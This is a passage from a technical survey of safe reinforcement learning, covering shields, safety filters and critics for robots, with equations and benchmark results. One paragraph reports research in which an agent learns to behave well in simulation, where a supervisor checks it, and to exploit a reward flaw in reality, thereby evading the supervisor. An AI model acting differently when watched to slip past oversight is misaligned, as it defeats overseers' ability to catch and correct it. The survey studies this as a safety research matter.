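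The component's own interventions also distort what it learns. When the recovery policy takes over, the agent never finds out what the rejected action would have done. The published pseudocode makes this worse because it records the rejected action with the outcome of the action that replaced it. If it were implemented as written, a successful recovery would teach the critic that the rejected action had been safe. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but such an error could do no harm after deployment if the critic were frozen.

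Despite these risks, a critic that keeps learning can correct its mistakes. A frozen critic that misjudges a damaged robot will repeat the error however often the robot falls. If a frozen critic is too strict, it will permanently block useful actions, and the walking robot of Srinivasan and colleagues earned much more reward once its critic could learn online. Luo and colleagues do not report what happens if the critic stops learning after the second phase. That experiment would show how much of MESA's benefit comes from the initial adjustment and how much from the later updates.

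A 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They trained whole policies, with no separate protective component, to control a robot arm that must not tip over a mug. The CPO agent's violations rose sharply when the task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button, although the constraint stayed the same, and rose again when the button task returned later. An agent that combined elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for violations had no such spikes, but it succeeded at only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO.

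The study's other results suggest that the drop in success came from the penalty rather than from preserving old weights. With elastic weight consolidation alone, the success rate was 88 percent, almost the same as the 89 percent of ordinary PPO. Adding the penalty lowered it to 14 percent. An arm that rarely succeeds at its task also has fewer chances to knock over a mug, so the low violation count is only weak evidence that the agent retained the constraint.

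A compromise between freezing everything and updating everything is to let the critic adapt after a known change, such as a repair, and then freeze it until the next one. This works only if something detects the change and the agent can adjust before it does damage. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a test for the second condition, which compares how much adaptation a predicted change will require with how much the agent can manage in the available time. If the change requires more than the agent can manage, ordinary learning counts as unsafe, and the agent needs stronger measures such as tighter constraints or a shield. In the experiments, violations were lower early in training, but the evaluation did not fully examine the effect on task performance.

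Another option is to update only the component's model of the physics. The safety controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns online to predict the part of a system's motion that its existing model does not capture. In physical experiments, another adaptive controller broke its constraint when the dynamics changed drastically, because it could not model the change accurately enough. The *Neural Barriers* controller was more stable at the beginning with a warm start, and with pretraining it stayed safe throughout a test in turbulent wind. Any component that learns online has the most difficulty just after a change, and earlier data helped during that period here, as it did in MESA.

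### Meta-learned safety since MESA

Some later research adapts the task policy directly and tries to prove how safe it will be. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on lost reward and constraint violations for gradient-based meta-learning. The bounds tighten as the tasks become more alike, but they are averages over tasks, so they guarantee little for a single robot with an unusual fault, where protection matters most.

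Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, keep one fixed element. During training in a simulator, their algorithm learns a set of good policies for different tasks and one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint on all of them. On a new task, it begins with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in better ones. It does so by drawing one policy at random and following it throughout. Suppose the cautious policy meets the constraint with a margin of 0.2, and another policy might miss it by 0.3. The agent can then choose the other policy up to 40 percent of the time, because

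$$0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0 .$$

With high probability, every mixture the algorithm deploys satisfies the constraint. But the constraint applies to the average over the mixture, and in this example the agent would follow a policy that breaks it in four out of ten runs. That may be acceptable for energy use or wear, but much less so for collisions. The method also assumes that some policy is safe on every possible task. Ni and Kamgarpour tested it in a grid world, where it explored safely and learned faster than the methods they compared it with. They note that an earlier method by Xu and Zhu (2025) guarantees safety during adaptation only if the new task is known in advance.

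The recent critic most similar to MESA's is in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026). This critic estimates the best-case safety value from the robot's state and a belief about the current task, which a second network infers from recent experience. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. After meta-training, all the weights are frozen. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adapts without changing any weights.

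In principle, a belief about the robot's dynamics lets the critic handle a kick that is safe on one robot and dangerous on another. If recent movements suggest a 90 percent chance that the joint is dead, the estimated risk of a fall is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. If they suggest a 10 percent chance, it is 0.06. The same frozen network can produce both estimates, so the component can adjust without being retrained.

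Li and colleagues tested their method on two half-cheetah benchmarks with a speed limit, using three runs each. In one, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, it had to match a target speed, which was sometimes above the limit. The method kept violations near zero and earned competitive reward, whereas a version with an adaptive multiplier reduced violations, but not to near zero. The researchers left out gradient-based safe meta-learning methods because they could not get these to work well with the same amount of experience.

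Within each benchmark, however, only the reward changed from task to task. The robot's body and the speed limit stayed the same, so the correct best-case safety value was also the same for every task, and the critic could estimate it without a belief. The theory allows for different dynamics, but neither benchmark tests them, for example by disabling a joint. MESA's experiments with damaged robots are therefore the more direct test of whether a meta-learned critic can adjust to new dynamics, although MESA's critic has to keep changing its weights to do so.

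## Frozen shields that read the task from recent experience

MESA's critic adjusts to a new robot by changing its weights, which can make it forget what it learned earlier. A frozen component can also adjust if it receives the recent interaction history as input, because that history contains evidence of how the robot responds to actions and where it has incurred costs.

### A budget check for an in-context policy

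*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a component, Q-Barrier, to SCARED, a policy from the earlier paper *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. SCARED is a transformer whose input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of past episodes, as well as a target for the cost that the agent may still incur. Its weights stay fixed after training, so its behaviour in a new environment improves over several episodes only because the history grows.

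SCARED has learned to take the cost target into account, but nothing checks whether a particular action is likely to exceed the budget. Q-Barrier adds this check. An encoder turns the current state and the history into a vector. The policy uses one projection of this vector to propose actions, and four cost critics use another projection, $z_t$, to estimate how much cost will follow each action before the episode ends. To guard against underestimates, the shield uses the highest of the four estimates, $Q_C^+$. The barrier is the remaining budget minus this predicted cost:

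$$b_t(a) = B_t - Q_C^+(z_t, a),$$

where $B_t$ is the episode's cost budget minus the cost incurred so far. The default shield does not forbid actions with a negative barrier but makes them less likely:

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\,-b_t(a))\big).$$

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and has already spent 7, so it has 3 left. It can move in three directions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Predicted cost | Barrier | Probability after reweighting |
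|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.60 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0.22 |
| Left | 0.30 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Back | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.28 |

If the agent had spent only 4, all three barriers would be positive and the policy's probabilities would not change. A fixed penalty on predicted cost would discourage going forward in both cases.

In this example, the shielded agent still chooses an action that it expects to exceed the budget 72 percent of the time. The shield's softness depends on the units of cost, because the implementation multiplies costs by a constant before taking the exponential. With a constant of 10, the probability of going back would rise to 98 percent. A hard version of the shield chooses only among actions with a non-negative barrier and takes the lowest-cost action if there are none.

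The deployed shield is also more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the benchmark. At 1.25, a remaining budget of 3 counts as 3.75, so the shield would allow going left even though the critics predict it will exceed the actual budget by 0.5.

When actions are continuous, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy and reweights them. It has no recovery policy, so it can't choose an action the policy would never propose.

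Q-Barrier's critics estimate risk under the current policy rather than the best-case safety value, so they would become unreliable if the policy were retrained. Freezing them is more reasonable here because the policy's weights are also frozen and the policy and critics receive the same history. But the experiments don't test whether Q-Barrier would protect a task policy whose weights keep changing.

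### What the margin theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how much the barrier can shrink from one step to the next:

$$\max_{a'} b_{t+1}(a') \;\ge\; b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\,\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the highest barrier among the candidate actions at the next step. $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critics' estimate fell short of the cost of the current step plus the lowest predicted cost of continuing. A learned model predicts the next encoded state with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ limits how fast the critics' estimates can change with the encoded state. If the chosen action has a barrier of 2, $\Delta_t$ is 0.5 and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.3, then at least one action at the next step has a barrier of 1.2 or more.

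The theorem does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget, because neither the theorem nor the training method limits how large the errors can be. When the researchers ran a slightly different, discounted version of the check on test runs, the critics' estimates were high enough in only 70 to 90 percent of transitions, depending on the benchmark. Taking the highest of the four estimates was meant to help, but on two of the five benchmarks it did slightly worse than taking their average.

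The errors also add up over an episode. An extension of the theorem limits how far the agent can exceed its budget to the sum of the one-step errors, plus a term for each time the shield doesn't choose the lowest-cost action. An average error of 0.05 per step would total 10 over a 200-step episode, but the benchmarks with episodes of that length have budgets of at most 5. The theorem and its extension use the true remaining budget, while the deployed shield uses the enlarged one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not certify that the shielded agent is safe.

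### Results on five benchmarks

In three of the benchmarks, the agent has to find a goal and avoid hazards that it can't sense from a distance. SafeDarkRoom is a grid world, while SafetyPoint and SafetyCar use simulated robots. During training, goals and hazards lie mostly near the centre of the map, and in the tests they lie mostly near the edges. In SafetyAnt and SafetyHalfCheetah, a robot has to run at a target speed. The test speeds are new but come from the same range as the training speeds.

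The table gives averages over 100 test tasks for three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Return, SCARED | Return, Q-Barrier | Cost, SCARED | Cost, Q-Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| SafetyAnt | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On SafetyAnt, Q-Barrier reduced cost by 74 percent and increased the return. On SafetyHalfCheetah, it reduced cost by 81 percent but lost 39 percent of the return. On average over a range of budgets, its return was higher than SCARED's by 36 percent on SafetyPoint and 10 percent on SafetyCar. Q-Barrier exceeded its average budget only when that budget was close to zero. SafeMeta, a method by Xu and Zhu that adapts by updating weights, had a higher return than Q-Barrier on SafetyHalfCheetah, but its average cost was about 6 when the budget was 1.

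These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the shield, because Q-Barrier also changes how the policy trains. The policy uses the same encoder as the barrier, and that encoder learns to predict the next encoded state, the reward and the cost. On SafeDarkRoom, the researchers tested this extra training without the barrier and got a return of 0.81 and a cost of 2.00. The full method had a return of 0.90 and a cost of 0.92. So about two thirds of the gain in return over SCARED came without the barrier, but the reduction in cost depended on it, which is good evidence that the barrier improves safety in the grid world.

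While the agent had budget left, a single action drawn from the policy passed the check 99.9 percent of the time on SafetyPoint and 99.5 percent of the time on SafetyCar. The shield acts only on failing actions, so it can account for very little of the gain on these two benchmarks, most of which probably came from the extra training. The budgets were also generous, at 10 to 50 per episode before being multiplied by 1.5, while SCARED's average cost was about 3 to 4 after the first episodes.

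SafetyHalfCheetah had the opposite problem. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed, and drawing 16 candidates instead of one barely helped. The shield executed an action with a negative barrier in 25.8 percent of decisions. Yet the actual cost averaged only 0.35, with budgets between 0 and 5, so the critics probably often overestimated the cost. Kwon and colleagues note that the dynamics model had its largest prediction error on this benchmark. That error may explain the overestimates, but the link is indirect because the shield doesn't use this model to choose actions.

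### Too little history and too much

A shield that depends on history has little information at the start of a new task. Q-Barrier initially incurred more cost than SCARED on both SafetyPoint and SafetyCar. Its cost fell below SCARED's in the third episode on SafetyPoint and the second on SafetyCar, and from then on it was 25 percent lower on SafetyPoint and 20 percent lower on SafetyCar. But averaged over whole runs in the tests with different budgets, the reductions were only 2 and 1 percent, because the first few episodes cancelled out nearly all of the later reductions. With such large budgets, much of this early cost may have been within the constraint, and the agent also earned more reward during those episodes.

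The agent cannot avoid entering some hazards early on in these environments, because it discovers a hazard only by entering it. MESA likewise needed examples of violations from the new robot before its critic could adjust. Until the history includes entering a hazard, the critics rely on what was typical in training, which is misleading here because the hazards have moved from the centre to the edges. A critic with an empty history may therefore be too lenient at the edges.

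An experiment on SafeDarkRoom shows how protection depends on the length of the histories used in training:

| Steps of history in training | Cost in episode 10 | Cost in episode 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (about 10 episodes) | 1.15 | 4.66 |
| 1,500 (about 50 episodes) | 2.38 | 0.62 |

Training on short histories gave better protection early on, but the agent became much less safe once its history grew longer than any it had trained on.

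Cutting the history to the length used in training does not solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues ran the SafetyPoint and SafetyCar agents for 100 episodes and kept only the last 1,500 steps, about 20 episodes. On SafetyPoint, the cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, and the return fell by almost half. On SafetyCar, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. One possible cause, which the researchers did not test, is that the window no longer includes the early episodes in which the agent found the hazards. An agent that avoids a hazard for 20 episodes would then lose the evidence that the hazard exists.

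### A safety value for state and belief

Li and colleagues represent the uncertainty about a new task explicitly. Their theory defines an information state $s = (x, b)$, where $x$ is the robot's physical state and $b$ is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task. After an action $u$, the agent makes an observation $o$, consisting of the reward, the next physical state and a measurement of whether that state is safe. Bayes' rule then updates the belief. Let $F(s,u,o)$ be the resulting information state, and let $g(s)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The best-case safety value satisfies the Bellman equation

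$$Q_h^*(s,u) = g(s) \sum_{o} P(o\,|\,s,u)\, \max_{u'} Q_h^*\big(F(s,u,o),\,u'\big).$$

Here the safest later actions can depend on what the agent learns along the way.

This can change which action is safest now. For example, a robot approaching an edge might have two ways to brake. If its joint is healthy, the first always works and the second fails 60 percent of the time. If the joint is damaged, the reverse is true. An agent that considers both conditions equally likely gives each brake a safety value of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. If the agent still has time to make a small, harmless movement that reveals the joint's condition, that movement has a value of 1, because the agent can then choose the brake that works.

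The equation has a technical problem. For a safe state in which the agent can remain forever, it states only that the value equals itself, which is true of any number. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}^*(s,u) = g(s)\Big[(1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h \sum_{o} P(o\,|\,s,u)\, \max_{u'} Q_{h,\gamma_h}^*\big(F(s,u,o),\,u'\big)\Big].$$

For the same state, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h V$, whose only solution is 1. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe in an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma_h$ after each step. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an unavoidable violation ten steps ahead gives a value of about 0.10, and one a hundred steps ahead gives about 0.63.

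The filter intervenes if the estimated value is below $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant. If $\delta$ were 0.05, it would intervene in both cases.

The practical algorithm loses part of what the theory offers. Its encoder summarises the history as a normal distribution over a vector that describes the task, but the critic receives only one random sample from that distribution, with no indication of how uncertain it is. The training target uses the same sample for the next step, so the critic does not learn how new observations will change the belief. In the braking example, the critic would receive a sample that suggests one condition or the other and could rate the corresponding brake as almost perfectly safe, so nothing would lead it to rate the test movement higher.

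The two half-cheetah benchmarks would not reveal this weakness, because the tasks within each one differ only in reward. In the benchmark with two running directions, the speed limit is 6, and the agent trains on both directions. In the other, the limit is 1.5, and the target speeds range from 0 to 3, with 100 tasks for training and 30 for testing. At target speeds below the limit, the agent earned about as much reward as PEARL, a standard meta-learning method without a safety mechanism. At higher targets, it gave up reward to keep violations low. Li and colleagues plot violations against meta-training progress, not against the amount of history from the new task, so the results don't show how well the filter protects the agent in its first steps on that task.

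### Inferring friction and mass

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use the history only to work out how the robot moves. Before the policy starts learning, they train a set of neural networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$, called basis functions. A weighted sum of their outputs predicts the next state:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

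The basis functions then stay fixed. The weights $b_i$ come from a least-squares fit to recent transitions, so they change when the robot becomes heavier or the floor more slippery. The policy also receives these weights as input.

The shield predicts where each candidate action would lead and checks the distance to the nearest hazard. To allow for prediction errors, it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin $\Gamma_t$ based on past errors. The margin is meant to cover a chosen share of future errors, in this case 98 percent. For a simple distance rule, the safety score is the predicted clearance minus $2\Gamma_t$, because the positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong.

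With a margin of 0.03, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.10 scores 0.04 and passes, while one with a predicted clearance of 0.05 scores $-0.01$ and fails. If the predictions became less reliable and the margin grew to 0.06, both actions would fail. The shield chooses at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass. If no action passes, it takes the one with the highest score.

To save time, the shield makes these checks only when the robot is close to a hazard, which happened in 7 to 29 percent of steps, depending on the robot and the task. The shield can't have intervened more often than that, and many of the actions it checked may have passed.

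Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the share of errors that the margin fails to cover and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. With $\delta = 0.02$, the bound is 2 percent if a safe action is always available, and 6.9 percent if none is available on 5 percent of steps. In the eight simulated tasks, the base algorithm without the shield already kept its violation rate between 0.6 and 2.5 percent, so even the lower bound promises little improvement. The proof also assumes that the margin keeps its 98 percent coverage as conditions change and that the agent's state reveals where the obstacles are.

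During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. The researchers combined the shield with a training term that discourages the policy from unsafe actions. They report that the combination balanced return and violations better than six other safe-learning methods, even though those methods received the true physical parameters.

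Their more detailed results for different numbers of candidate actions are mixed. When a point robot had to reach a goal, the violation rate fell from 2.50 percent with the base algorithm to between 1.96 and 2.34 percent. When it had to press buttons, the rate fell from 1.69 to 1.58 percent with 50 candidates but rose to between 1.98 and 2.43 percent with 5, 10 or 20. Each figure is based on three training runs. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear pattern to random sampling and large prediction errors.

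This shield, too, is weakest when it has little data. It applies no margin for the first 100 steps of every episode, while it collects the errors it needs to set one. These steps are a tenth of a 1,000-step episode, and they come just after the physical parameters have changed.

The method has an advantage over Q-Barrier for policies that keep learning, because its basis functions stayed fixed while the policy trained for two million steps and its distance check doesn't depend on what the policy will do later. However, the shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so, like the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, it may react too late if the robot needs a longer distance to stop.

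### Changing the hazard with an image

A robot can infer friction from its past movements, but not that its user now wants a different part of the table kept clear. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with a picture. In the paper's example, a robot arm sweeping clutter from a table must keep objects out of a region in one job and gather them there in the next.

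AnySafe builds on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a vector $z$ and predicts how actions will change it. The same network turns the user's picture of a failure into a vector $z_c$. A further network projects both vectors into a space where similar failures lie close together, and the margin $\ell(z; z_c)$ is minus the cosine similarity of the projections. The current state counts as a failure if the margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. The safety value is

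$$V(z;z_c) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z;z_c) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z;z_c),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z';z_c)\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, this value is roughly the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid the failure. Suppose the threshold is $-0.8$. If a proposed action leads to a state from which the robot can't avoid a similarity of 0.85, the value is about $-0.85$ and a safety policy takes over. If the robot can keep the similarity down to 0.6, the action passes.

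AnySafe also uses conformal prediction, but to choose the threshold. A person labels pairs of images that show the same failure. With 99 pairs and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest margin, and the filter should recognise at least 90 percent of new pairs like these. The guarantee does not extend to predicting failures. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value and assume that its errors are small.

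They prepare the filter for constraints it hasn't seen by drawing random images from the world model's data, treating each as a possible failure and training the filter inside the model. In a simulated driving task, the data consisted of 4,000 trajectories with random steering and no failure labels. They report that the filter performed about as well as filters trained for a single constraint, both in this task and on a real robot arm.

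AnySafe applies the constraint from the first step because it doesn't have to encounter a hazard to learn about it. But someone has to know about the danger beforehand and have an image of it. Unlike the adaptive shield, the method also doesn't infer changes in the robot's dynamics from its history.

### What each component must have seen in training

Freezing the weights moves most of the burden to training, which has to cover everything the component may later need to recognise.

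| Component | What identifies the new task | Experience needed in training | What differed between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Barrier | past states, actions, rewards and costs | many environments, with costs | layout of goals and hazards, or target speed |
| Filter of Li and colleagues | a sampled description of the task, inferred from history | many tasks, with violations marked | running direction or target speed |
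| Adaptive shield | weights fitted to recent transitions | 1,000 episodes with varied physical parameters | gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction |
| AnySafe | the user's picture of a failure | recorded images and actions, plus labelled pairs for the threshold | the constraint |

Q-Barrier and the filter of Li and colleagues learn from costs or violations during training, so they need a simulator or another setting where failures do little harm. The adaptive shield needs no examples of violations to learn the dynamics, because its designers write the distance rule. Writing such a rule is practical for obstacles with known positions, but much harder for something like a spill.

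A long history helps only if the component has learned in training which patterns in it matter. A network trained on robots of different weights may learn to infer weight from the way a robot accelerates, but nothing in that training would teach it to recognize a dead joint. The adaptive shield is somewhat more flexible because the fit can weight its basis functions in ways that never occurred in training, although the functions themselves are fixed. Luo and colleagues disabled joints in their experiments with MESA, but the main experiments with these four components did not, so whether a frozen shield could cope with that kind of damage remains untested.

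## What the policy learns behind a filter, and what it loses in performance

When a protective component changes an action, the environment responds to a different action from the one the task policy proposed. The learning algorithm has to credit the reward to one of the two. That choice affects whether the policy learns to avoid corrections, ignores them or comes to depend on them.

In the earlier example of a safety layer, an agent 0.03 units short of a limit proposes a move of 0.08, and the layer shortens it to 0.03. The agent then receives the reward for the shorter move.

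### Crediting the proposed action

MLIN and IR²L credit the reward to the action the policy proposed, even when the filter changes that action. If the policy proposes 0.08 and the filter changes it to 0.03, PPO records the action 0.08 with the reward for moving 0.03. This effectively makes the filter part of the environment, and the record is accurate in the sense that proposing 0.08 does result in a move of 0.03.

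The drawback is that proposals of 0.04 and 0.10 lead to the same move and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives every proposal past the limit the same value, so its gradient there is zero and the policy gets no signal to move back towards 0.03. A less accurate critic may have a nonzero gradient there, which can help by chance.

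An instinct network that blends actions weakens the policy's learning signal, but removes it only when the modulation signal $m$ is 0. At $m = 0.25$, proposals that differ by 0.04 lead to moves that differ by only 0.01.

With exploration noise, the policy can even earn more by proposing moves past the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.03 units away, the agent earns more the closer it gets, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the mean proposal is 0.03, half of the proposals fall short and the filter cuts the other half back to 0.03, so the average move is only 0.010. If the mean is 0.10, nearly all proposals exceed the limit and the average move is 0.028. Learning therefore pushes the mean further into the blocked region. This does no harm while the filter is in place, but without it the mean action would carry the agent 0.07 units past the limit.

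Some methods instead make the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. Aliasing then appears in the filter's derivative. If the filter shortens a move of $(0.08, 0.02)$ to $(0.03, 0.02)$, a small change in the proposed horizontal move does not change the executed move, so the horizontal part of the gradient is zero while the vertical part still passes through.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same optimal value. They also prove that the updates are identical for a class of algorithms with random policies, though this proof leaves out PPO because of its extra modifications. With deterministic policies the updates differ, and in the experiments aliasing did more damage when the algorithm differentiated through the filter. With suitable remedies, however, differentiating through the filter could match or beat the other approach.

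### Crediting the executed action

Recording the executed action looks more accurate, since the agent really did move by 0.03. But PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, and a policy with a mean of 0.08 rarely proposes exactly 0.03. For a normal distribution, each recorded action $a$ moves the mean $\mu$ in proportion to

$$\hat A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where the advantage $\hat A$ is the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction. Suppose the filter shortens every proposal to 0.03 and the outcome is slightly worse than the critic predicted. The update then pushes the mean away from 0.03 and further past the limit, although every proposal there has the same outcome. Had the algorithm recorded the proposals, which lie on both sides of the mean, the pushes would have cancelled out on average. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering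 While Training*, therefore state that algorithms of this kind must store the proposal.

Q-learning can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose, so it can store the executed action without this bias. However, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the values for an environment with no action modification. The resulting policy is the best one for an agent without a filter, and it keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks.

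For example, a robot can reach its goal through a short corridor that ends at a hazard or by a longer, safe route. Crossing the hazard would earn a reward of 10, the long route earns 6, and waiting earns nothing. If the robot learned the value of crossing before it had a filter, it enters the corridor and proposes to cross. The filter makes it wait. The algorithm records that waiting earned nothing and leaves the value of crossing at 10, so the robot proposes to cross again. If the algorithm instead assigned the zero reward to the proposed action, the value of crossing would fall until the robot turned back and took the long route.

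The convergence proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A strict filter prevents this, because the agent never executes a blocked action. The estimated value of that action depends on how the designer initialised the table or how a neural network extrapolates from other actions, and it may be much too high.

A policy that ignores its filter is inefficient, but it has no incentive to evade the filter. Langlois and Everitt built a small game in which an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality and can exploit a flaw in the reward in either. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the policy and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. Q-learning kept choosing the real task and trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting. An evolutionary method, which learns only from the total reward of whole policies, found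 a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. A learner that accounts for interventions can therefore also learn to evade them, which matters when the protective component misses some unsafe behavior.

### Penalising corrections

A common remedy for aliasing is to credit the proposal but subtract a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_p - a_f\rVert^2 .$$

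With $\alpha = 10$, a proposal of 0.10 in the example incurs a penalty of 0.049, and a proposal of 0.04 incurs a penalty of 0.001. The policy now has an incentive to return to 0.03.

If the filter leaves every safe action alone, the penalty does not change the best return a noise-free policy can reach, because the policy can propose the corrected action directly and avoid the penalty. But a noisy policy centred on the limit still incurs a penalty of about 0.0125 per step, so it learns to reduce its noise or stay further from the limit. If the filter also corrects harmless actions, the penalty trains the policy to avoid those too.

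Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how the penalty affects dependence on the filter. They trained a simulated quadcopter with PPO to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Their filter uses a model of the quadcopter to plan 20 steps ahead and changes an action as little as possible while keeping a safe plan available. Some policies trained behind the filter, and others met it only in the final test:

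| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

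At low penalties, the policy could barely follow the path without the filter. At a penalty of 10, it earned the same average return with and without the filter, though the results varied much more without it. This policy still broke constraints when it flew unfiltered, so a good return does not show that a policy has learned to be safe without the filter.

Training behind the filter raised the filtered return by 7 percent over training without a filter or penalty. But the gain over the best unfiltered baseline, which paid a penalty for violations, was only about 2 percent, well within the spread of the results. The clearer benefit was the near absence of violations during training. (A few remained because the researchers let the filter relax its constraints slightly when it could find no feasible plan.)

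Training with the filter also made the flight smoother. A policy trained without its filter may repeatedly steer toward a limit while the filter corrects it, which produces jerky motion known as chattering. When the policy was trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1, the control inputs changed less than half as fast as when it was trained with neither.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the filtered policies also started every training episode from a state the filter could certify as safe. When the researchers tested the changes separately, these safe starts considerably improved both learning speed and final return.

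On a real quadcopter, with five flights per method and the filter on in every flight, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of a possible 375. The policy trained without filter or penalty scored 263.5, and the one trained with a violation penalty scored 311.7. Training with the filter again looked much more valuable against the simple baseline, a gain of 52.6 points, than against the stronger one, a gain of 4.4.

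### When filtering leaves the best return unchanged

These experiments can't show whether a filter must reduce the best return an agent could eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that, under strict assumptions, it need not.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. It corresponds to the winning region of a temporal-logic shield. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of all such actions. A perfect filter $F$ satisfies two conditions:

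$$F(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad F(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action.

The theorem has three parts. An agent that starts in $\Omega^*$ stays there throughout training, whatever its policy does. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges behind the filter. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, that policy with the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

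The proof of the last part rests on one equation. For any estimate $V$ of future reward,

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,F(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\}.$$

On the left, the policy may propose anything and the filter corrects it. On the right, the policy chooses among safe actions only. The two sides are equal because the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions. Solving the filtered problem therefore solves the safe one, and the policy needs no information about the filter. (The learning algorithm has to credit the proposed action, since the proof treats the filter as part of the environment.)

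The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the dynamics, rewards and filter stay the same during training. A frozen component meets the condition on the filter, but MESA's critic does not because it keeps learning. The algorithm's requirements, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold behind the filter.

The theorem uses the best policy that never fails as its benchmark, not an unconstrained one. It does not address how long learning takes. Because a safe action must rule out every possible failure, an environment with unbounded random disturbances may contain no safe actions.

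### What an imperfect filter changes

If a filter blocks some safe actions, the maximum on the left is taken over a smaller set. The best return falls whenever the agent needs one of the blocked actions, and training cannot recover the loss. Small losses also accumulate. If the filter always leaves an action at most $\delta$ worse than the best safe one, the total loss can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

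Instinct networks can be restrictive because blending can rule out safe moves along with dangerous ones. Grbic and Risi tuned the reward of the IR²L instinct partly so that the instinct would not stop the policy from learning.

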